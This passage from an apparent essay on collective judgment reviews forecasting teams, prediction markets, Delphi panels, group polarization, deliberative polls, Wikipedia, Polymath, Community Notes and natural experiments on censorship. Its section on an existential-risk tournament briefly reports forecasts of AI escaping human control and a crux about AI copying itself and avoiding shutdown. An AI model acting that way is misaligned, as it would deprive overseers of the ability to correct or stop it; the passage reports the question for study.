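| First year | Untrained, first week | Untrained, last week | Probability training, first week | Probability training, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Team | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

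Overall, people in teams were more accurate than people who only saw the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than people working alone. Anyone who can see other people's forecasts can improve by moving towards their average, without learning any new facts. If team members had done only this, they should have scored about the same as the people who saw the crowd's forecasts. They did better, so something besides the numbers helped them.

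Discussion alone may not explain the teams' advantage. The project also taught team members to keep high standards of evidence and to criticise constructively, and showed them how their team ranked against others. People who wrote more comments were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and keen forecasters may comment more. Teams also updated their forecasts more often, but Mellers and colleagues found that their advantage remained after allowing for that and for when people first answered.

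Teams of up to 15 did better than solitary forecasters again in the second year. These results look more favorable to exchanging ideas than the laboratory experiments in which people saw each other's yes-or-no votes and the majority simply grew. But the forecasters gave probabilities, and they had weeks to look for more evidence.

For the second year, the project also put the 60 best performers from the first, whom it called superforecasters, into five elite teams. They beat every other group by a wide margin. In the last week of a question, their scores averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. They also revised more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues think that working together accelerated their learning, but the project assigned none of the 60 to work alone, so we can't tell how much of their advantage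 came from the elite teams and how much from their own talent and effort.

Teams could still be badly wrong. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates over time. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored an average of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

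The volunteers were also unusual. All had degrees, 83 percent were men, and according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The tournament score also gave them a clear incentive to be right, which many committees lack.

### Prediction markets and Delphi panels

The table scores forecasters individually, so it shows that people in teams became better forecasters, but not that a team beats the combined forecasts of people who never met. A later comparison between the project's forecasters and a prediction market came closer to testing that.

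In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar, a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60 percent. A trader who thinks the true chance is 80 percent expects to profit by buying, and her purchases push the price up. The market rewards her for revealing her opinion through her trades but gives her no reason to explain it, and she may prefer to keep her evidence to herself.

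In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported on more than 2,400 participants whom the project had randomly assigned to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for its typical errors. The best method therefore used both the exchange of ideas within teams and statistical aggregation, since a simple average left out much of what the forecasters knew.

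A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. However, forecasts can match observed rates without being useful. If it rains on a third of days, a forecaster who gives a one-in-three chance of rain every morning will match the observed rate perfectly without helping anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

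The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people exchange reasons anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a superior in public or defend an earlier mistake. Experts separately send estimates to a coordinator, who returns a summary, often with the arguments for the outlying answers. The experts revise their estimates over several rounds, and the final answer is usually the average or median of the last round.

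Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi panels beat the average of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, lost in 2 and tied in 2. They beat ordinary discussion groups in 5 comparisons, lost in 1 and tied in 2. The advantage may be small on general-knowledge questions. Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong gave 227 people ten factual questions in 2011 and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi, face-to-face meetings, prediction markets and groups whose members wrote down estimates before talking. Delphi did beat a simple average of the first estimates, while the markets improved little on that average. Participants liked talking in person best.

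### Four months of paid argument

Forecasting teams usually start without a strong attachment to any answer, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together people who disagreed and paid them to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists debated the chances of disasters such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI escaping human control. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that they exchanged millions of words.

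The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the medians were still far apart at the end. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the announcement complained that debating in comment threads was slow, with replies sometimes taking more than a week, and that many of the notes they had to read looked hasty. One commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters.

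To find out whether better conditions would help, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find exactly where they disagree. The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not what changed their minds.

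The project examined several possible explanations:

- Lack of effort or understanding explained little. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.
- Different expectations for the next few years explained little too. The participants searched for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should close only about 5 percent of the gap.
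- Different expectations for the long run mattered more. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI, 40 and 30 percent.
- The groups also began from different pictures of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived.

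People who start from such different assumptions don't share the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires, so they could argue honestly and still disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for the larger tournament, which is that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They suggest people did this more freely when they wouldn't soon face an embarrassing result. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how many others shared their long-range fears. This explanation is harder to apply to the sceptics, whose forecasts also had no early test.

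Even scientists who design experiments together to settle a dispute often fail to convert their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had tried such collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Several said they had learned when each side's theory held.

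### Which group was more accurate?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The experts did better on four measures of AI progress, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 percent. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance to one of these outcomes, AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts were further off because they expected cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the superforecasters did.

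Simply predicting that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue, was more accurate than the typical forecaster in either group. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, even though participants had failed to persuade each other. But people with accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the long term than others, so the results don't show which side is right about extinction.

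Later evidence also suggests that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less than superforecasters.

Events may be narrowing a disagreement between experts and superforecasters that argument did not resolve. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, a different panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the difference. However, the question covered only AI's importance, and people who agree that AI will matter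 enormously can still disagree about whether it will kill them.

### Group polarization

Discussion may not change the minds of people who disagree, but it tends to make the views of like-minded people more extreme, an effect called group polarization. In a 1969 experiment in France, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, while their mild dislike of Americans grew stronger.

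Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms by which discussion can make a group's views more extreme. One is persuasive arguments. If most of a group leans one way, most of the arguments its members know will favor that side, and each member will hear some that are new to her. The other is social comparison. People like to think they are at least as committed as their friends to a view the group admires, so when they learn that others hold it more strongly, they shift to match them. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both mechanisms operate, but that arguments generally have the larger effect.

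A group can be right to take a more extreme view after discussion. Suppose three people each start out thinking a claim is 50 percent likely, and each then sees independent evidence that raises this to 70 percent. If they pool their evidence, all three should be about 93 percent sure. Polarization misleads a group when the evidence isn't independent, when members have heard only one side's arguments, or when they shift only to keep up with one another.

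In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie organized discussions among about 60 people in Colorado, and they published the results in 2007. They chose liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs so that each group of about six was like-minded. The groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and an international treaty on global warming, and tried to agree on a position on each. Participants also recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions.

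The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative. On the climate treaty, many conservatives began near the middle and ended firmly opposed. Opinions within each group became more alike, and the two cities ended further apart. People gave these answers anonymously, so they weren't just agreeing aloud to avoid conflict. But the experiment had only ten groups, and none mixed the two cities, so it can't show how much of the change came from the groups being like-minded.

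### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades organising discussions that usually turn out differently. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the issues for a day or more, and then answers the survey again. One of these polls, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A comparison group answered the same surveys without attending.

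Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from about four in five to two in five. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from about three in five to one in five. Members of each party also felt warmer towards the other.

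| | Colorado | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Members of each group | Like-minded | Politically mixed |
| Briefing materials | None | Arguments for and against each proposal |
| Moderators | None | Trained to let everyone speak |
| Experts to question | None | From opposing sides |
| Result | A common position, if possible | Private answers only |

Not having to reach a verdict may matter because members who need to agree have a reason to pressure those who are undecided. The Texas result was not unusual. In 2022 Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, and found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to adopt the views of their more privileged members. If anything, the groups became slightly more moderate.

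The two designs differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference prevents polarization. A Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund came closer. They grouped people with similar views on the status of the Swedish language, and randomly chose which groups would have a moderator and rules for respectful, reasoned discussion. Only the groups that talked freely polarized. This is evidence that, at least on that issue, a moderator and rules can keep like-minded people from becoming more extreme when they talk. Mill's comparison of free discussion with censorship did not address discussion under rules.

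### Does a changed opinion mean a better one?

Researchers can eventually score forecasts against events, but they have no comparable way to check whether a refugee policy is right. Moving towards the centre doesn't show that people's judgment improved, because if one party was right at the start, compromise took its members further from the truth.

Defenders of deliberative polls point instead to how opinions change. Participants usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards, and in several polls the people who learned most changed their opinions most. That suggests that information causes some of the change, but the information may come from the briefing booklet rather than the discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest and found that opinions changed more while jurors were reading, visiting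 the site and hearing witnesses than while they deliberated. The study covered only one small jury, and people may think harder about a booklet when they expect to discuss it.

Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of reading materials in New Haven, Connecticut. All participants received materials on two local issues, whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, and everyone answered questions between the two discussions. Discussion substantially changed opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, but only slightly changed opinions about the airport, on which many already had firm views.

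About a year after the America in One Room weekend, participants differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which began with the deliberation and continued afterwards. The event therefore changed people, but greater engagement does not necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

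## Observation of open platforms: Wikipedia, Polymath and Community Notes

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the questions and decided who would talk to whom. On open platforms, people make these choices themselves, and some keep contributing for years. Wikipedia, the Polymath mathematics projects and X's Community Notes all let nearly anyone contribute, but they have different ways of deciding which contributions to keep.

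### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and their changes usually appear at once. Each article has a public history, so other editors can quickly undo a bad change. Because a subject normally has only one article, people who disagree about it have to settle on one text or keep reversing each other's edits. They argue on a "talk page" attached to the article.

Wikipedia's rules limit which arguments can win. Articles must be neutral, readers must be able to check claims against published sources, and editors may not add original research. Even an expert has to cite a source rather than rely on her own authority. Strangers often find it easier to agree on whether a reliable source supports a claim than on whether the claim is true, so the rules make disputes easier to settle by demonstration. If editors still can't agree, administrators can lock the page or ban people.

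*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) examined whether political disagreement among editors makes articles better or worse, using more than 230,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. The researchers estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 to +1, based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. They measured how politically mixed an article's editors were by the variance of their scores. A computer program trained on Wikipedia editors' ratings graded each article's quality on a six-level scale.

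Articles with a more mixed group of editors got higher grades, even after allowing for length, number of edits and number of editors. The relationship was strongest for political articles, where one extra unit of variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19. But the maximum variance on this scale is 1, which would require half the editors at each extreme, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the estimate uses the same units, raising an article's variance by 0.04 would improve its odds of a higher grade by about 12 percent.

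The talk pages give some idea of how disagreement might help. Politically mixed groups argued more but were less abusive, kept to fewer subjects, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. One editor told Shi and colleagues that a dispute over the word "refugee" ended with legal arguments that would have convinced an impartial observer, much like Mill's disinterested bystander. Balance seemed to matter, because lone editors who challenged a page controlled by like-minded people were often banned.

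A whole edition of Wikipedia can have the same problem. For about a decade, a small group of nationalist administrators dominated the Croatian edition and blocked editors who objected to its distortions of history. Anyone could still join, but that didn't help much while one faction controlled the enforcement of the rules. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Croatian edition with neighbouring ones and reports that the ideological divisions among Serbian Wikipedia's editors were a strength.

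Wikipedia also affects what experts write. In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) measured its influence on scientific papers with a randomized test. They commissioned PhD students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, and posted a random half of them in January 2015 (Zastrow, 2017). The posted articles averaged 4,400 views a month, according to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that hosted the research.

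Later journal articles moved closer to the wording of the articles posted on Wikipedia. Innovation Growth Lab's *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* estimates that the posted articles influenced about one word in every 830 in related papers, and reports that papers cited in the Wikipedia articles gained citations. Greater scientific interest in some of the topics is unlikely to explain this, because the articles to post were chosen at random. The test shows that a free public store of knowledge influences specialists. It doesn't show that open editing produces good articles, since specialists wrote these, or that the influence improved the later papers.

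### Polymath

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. Mathematicians usually work on a problem alone or in small private groups. Gowers proposed that many people work on the same problem in public, each contributing a little.

The first Polymath project concerned the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which is about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The cells of an ordinary board can be labelled 11, 12, 13, 21 and so on up to 33. You make a line by writing a label with x in at least one position, then replacing every x with 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The label 1x gives 11, 12 and 13, and xx gives 11, 22 and 33. A board with n dimensions works the same way, with labels n digits long. The theorem implies that if you mark any fixed share of the cells, however small, a board with enough dimensions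 must contain a completely marked line.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the theorem in 1991, but with difficult methods from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a proof that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. According to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012), anyone could take part, mainly by commenting on the blogs of Gowers and Terence Tao. The rules discouraged people from working extensively on their own without reporting their progress. This kept participants in almost constant contact, whereas people looking for short routes in Bernstein's experiment did better with breaks from contact.

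Gowers and Michael Nielsen reported that 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments in 37 days. The group published its result under the collective pseudonym Polymath. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) gave the first elementary proof of the theorem and the first estimate of how many dimensions it requires. Other mathematicians later simplified the approach considerably in *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012).

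The collaboration was less massive than Gowers had imagined. Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed the comments in 2011 and found that a small share of participants wrote most of the content, although nearly everyone contributed something influential. They also found leadership important. Nobody knows whether Gowers, Tao and a few colleagues would have found the proof as quickly in private.

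Later projects had mixed results. One, on a problem about sequences posed by Paul Erdős, stalled in 2010, though Tao used part of its work when he solved the problem in 2015. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes a more successful one, which followed Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Participants reduced that figure to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, then reduced it to 600 with a new method, which the participants used to reach 246.

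The prime gap problem suited open collaboration because different people could improve different parts of the argument, and everyone could watch a single number fall. Work is harder to divide when a problem needs one new idea, and newcomers may struggle to catch up with hundreds of technical comments. These explanations are tentative because there have been only a few Polymath projects, and their leaders chose the problems.

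### How Community Notes chooses a note

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof works, but people arguing about politics on social media have no comparable way to settle disagreements. In Community Notes on X, volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If X simply counted these ratings, the larger political camp could decide which notes appeared.

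Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the program's original name, describe a model designed to avoid this. It predicts each rating, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, as follows:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. An algorithm infers all these values from the ratings, without anyone declaring a viewpoint. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the inferred viewpoints closely match the political left and right. A note generally appears only if iₙ is at least 0.40.

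Suppose 80 left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally generous, so iᵤ is 0 for each of them, and the overall mean is 0.3. They rate two notes.

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 82% | −0.45 | 0.25 |
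| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |

For note A, the model predicts an average rating of 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1 from raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 from those on the right, which matches the votes. It attributes much of A's support to shared politics, so A stays hidden even though more people liked it. Note B appears because both camps found it helpful.

The real model is stricter than this example because it also pulls scores towards zero. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this is equivalent to adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. If B had only ten ratings, equally favourable on average, its score would be 0.5 × 10/19 = 0.26, and it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The pull towards zero protects readers from notes that only a few friends have praised, but it also delays good notes.

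To test whether the notes inform people, Wojcik and colleagues randomly showed some Twitter users a misleading post with a note and others the same post without one. In the first main survey, notes selected by the model made people 41 percent less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by a large majority of raters. But the researchers had used that survey to choose the model, which probably inflated its result. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction was 26 percent.

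### Accuracy, delay and hidden notes

The notes that appear seem fairly accurate, though agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee truth, because both camps can share a mistake. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that 97 percent of a random sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. A note appeared on 7.0 percent of the posts Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6 percent of those it rated accurate. Grok can be wrong, and more than a third of the notes on posts it rated accurate added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

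Notes often appear too late to do much good. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes gained helpful status a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. The delay from the original post is longer, with a median of more than 15 hours according to the research organisation ISD and an average of 26 hours according to Laprevotte. Research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than a tenth if it appears after 48 hours.

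More than 90 percent of Community Notes never reached the public, according to a study of all 1.76 million notes that X had published data on up to March 2025 (reported in Fortune, 2025). Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met the model's other main requirements but scored too low. A third of these notes had favourable enough ratings, but too few.

Other notes fail because the camps disagree. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI program to write notes about the 2026 American midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral race. People and AI programs proposed notes on these claims, but none passed, even though the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims. A missing note is therefore poor evidence that a post is true, especially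 when the subject is partisan.

Community Notes may also make raters less independent. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to give ratings that match the notes' eventual outcomes before they can write notes themselves. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. They conclude that people were conforming to protect their standing.

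If they are right, X was weakening the disagreement its model depends on. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the program expanded soon afterwards, so other changes may have contributed. The researchers found that existing raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests new arrivals weren't the only cause. Even so, people who rate less according to their politics may be judging more fairly instead of conforming.

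### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, but people still rate the notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0 percent of AI notes appeared publicly in the first seven months, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. The programs and people chose different posts, so the difference doesn't prove that the AI notes were better.

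Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their program wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Only 13 percent of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18 percent of the human notes, probably because the AI notes usually arrived later and so received fewer ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

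AI now writes many of the Community Notes that the public sees. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the company's own AI writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown in June 2026. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers joined. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had notes only from AI and 30 percent only from people, so each covered posts that the other missed.

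The company trained its note-writing program on past ratings to predict what people will find helpful, which is not quite the same as what is true. One organisation also now writes about half the notes people see. If its program regularly misses a kind of error, human writers have to notice, because raters can only judge the notes that somebody proposes.

### Open entry, later filtering

On all three platforms, people contribute freely and their contributions are filtered afterwards. An unknown person with a good idea can show it to others without first persuading a gatekeeper. But all three platforms have rules, and much of their success seems to depend on the filtering.

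| | What a contribution must pass | What the filter may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Other editors, using rules on sources and neutrality | True claims that nobody has published |
| Polymath | Mathematicians checking the argument | Promising ideas that aren't yet precise |
| Community Notes | Raters with different viewpoints | Accurate notes that one camp dislikes |

These examples therefore support letting more people speak, but not abolishing moderation. They also show that when platforms filter contributions afterwards, a bad one may spread before anyone rejects it. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly said a television clip of a Boston protest was from 2017. The note never passed, but screenshots of it spread, and a senator repeated the claim.

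### What self-selection hides

People choose to join these platforms, so the results may not apply to people in general. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that editors who willingly work with political opponents may differ from those who avoid them, and that randomly assigned mixed groups might do no better than uniform ones. They reply that anyone who wants to influence Wikipedia's account of a subject has to deal with the article's other editors. That makes opponents harder to avoid, but the least patient editors can still leave. A good article may also attract a wider range of editors, in which case quality would cause diversity rather than the reverse.

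Self-selection affects the other platforms too. Polymath attracted people who thought they could help with a particular problem, and Community Notes raters choose which notes to judge. Observation can show that open groups sometimes produce excellent work and suggest how, but it can't show how well the same people would have done separately, or whether a committee of less willing members could copy their success. To test that, a platform would have to assign willing contributors at random to different groups or rules.

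### The decline of public questions

Open platforms also need people to keep contributing in public. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions that anyone can answer, and voting moves the best answers to the top. Later visitors with the same problem can read the answers instead of posting the question again. A chatbot can give one person an equally good answer, but nobody else can read it, correct it or add a better one.

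ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024), Stack Overflow received 240,000 to 280,000 new questions a month until January 2023, but fewer than 180,000 a month from April. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other trends, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with similar sites in Russian and Chinese and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. It estimates that ChatGPT reduced posting by about 16 percent. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate of a 25 percent reduction within six months.

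The lost questions were disproportionately easy. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) covers five years of posts and finds that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in topics where Stack Overflow already had plenty of material, while difficult questions became more common. If chatbots mainly replaced repeated questions, the public lost little. But newer users left more often than experienced ones, and answering easy questions is one way newcomers start contributing. The site could therefore end up with fewer experts, even if its best discussions continue for now.

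## Historical evidence from censorship, war and closed meeting places

Researchers can't cut off half the world's scientists from foreign journals to see whether they discover less, but wars, censors and new laws have sometimes done something similar to one group of people and not to a comparable group. Economists use these events, called natural experiments, to estimate the effect of the change. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, the people affected didn't choose their situation.

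Suppose a town loses its only library, and its inventors go from 40 patents a year to 30. Some of that fall may have nothing to do with the library. Over the same years, a similar town that kept its library went from 50 patents to 45. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the town that kept its library from the change in the town that lost it:

(30 − 40) − (45 − 50) = −5

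The library's closure reduced the number of patents by five a year if both towns would otherwise have lost the same number, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the towns moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened without the closure. If the first town's main factory shut in the same month, the estimate would wrongly attribute the factory's effect on patents to the library's closure.

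Events can restrict exchange by cutting off finished knowledge, by keeping people from meeting, or by making some views dangerous to state.

| Change | People or places affected | Comparison | What changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split of science after 1914 | Scientists who relied on enemy research | Scientists who relied on research from home | Finished knowledge, but also meetings |
| China's block on Google, 2014 | Inventors in China | Inventors nearby with similar patents | Finding finished knowledge |
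| New American patent libraries, 1975–1997 | Regions that got one | Similar regions | Finished knowledge |
| State bans on alcohol | Counties with legal saloons | Counties that were already dry | Chance meetings |
| Catholic lists of forbidden books | Banned authors | Other authors | Freedom to state forbidden views |

Research on these events mostly counts papers, patents and books. It therefore measures what people produced, not whether they became better thinkers.

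### Science after 1914

Before the First World War, scientists held 443 large international congresses in 15 years. From 1915 to 1918 they held seven. A German chemistry journal that used to reach Harvard's library in 26 days took about 500 days in 1917. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries organised a boycott that kept Germans and their wartime partners out of many conferences until 1926.

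*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. The First World War disrupted nearly everyone's work, so the study compared scientists by how much their field in their country had relied on leading research from the enemy camp. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from that camp, mainly from Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the number of papers the biochemists published each year fell by 33 percent relative to the biologists.

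Losing access to the best work did the most damage. The estimated loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

Citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to research from home, probably because scientists hadn't seen the new work. If they had been refusing to cite their enemies out of patriotism, citations to enemy papers from before the war would probably have fallen too, but they didn't.

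Separating the effect of the split from the general disruption of war is harder. If the split did the damage, scientists who relied on enemy research should have lost more than those who relied on foreign research from their own side. Their estimated loss was about twice as large, but for the top 1 percent of papers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.136). The evidence was stronger for the top 3 percent, especially with the strictest controls (p = 0.007). The affected scientists also hadn't caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended, which could mean that the damage lasted or that something else held their fields back.

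### Google and the patent libraries

On 1 June 2014, people in China suddenly lost access to Google. They could still reach scientific databases and specialist websites directly, so the block mainly made knowledge harder for inventors to find.

In a summary of *Shadow of the great firewall* (2020), Zheng and Wang explain that they used American patent filings to compare inventors in China with inventors of similar technologies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew less on knowledge far from their own specialities. The economic value of their inventions fell by about 8 percent, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group.

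Inventors with many collaborators narrowed their search less, perhaps because they could ask colleagues about unfamiliar fields. If so, conversation can partly replace a search engine.

The weakest assumption is that Chinese inventions would otherwise have followed the same trend as those of China's neighbours. China's economy was changing faster than most of theirs, and matching similar patents can't remove every difference. But Kong, Lin and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern after an earlier event, Google's withdrawal of its Chinese search service in 2010. In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, they report that Chinese firms' patenting declined in both quantity and quality, with larger declines at firms that depended more on foreign technology.

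If losing access reduces invention, gaining access should increase it. A patent has to describe how the invention works, but before the internet few inventors could easily read other people's patents. According to a Cato Institute research summary, from 1975 to 1997 patent libraries were the only places outside the patent office's headquarters where the American public could easily read them.

Furman, Nagler and Watzinger's *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021) found that local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent relative to similar regions after a patent library opened. Inventors also used more ideas from outside their region. The comparison between regions would be misleading if libraries tended to open where invention was about to grow anyway. But a 2018 version of the paper reported that the libraries' effect disappeared once the internet arrived, and a region booming for other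 reasons would have had no obvious cause to lose its lead then.

### When the saloons closed

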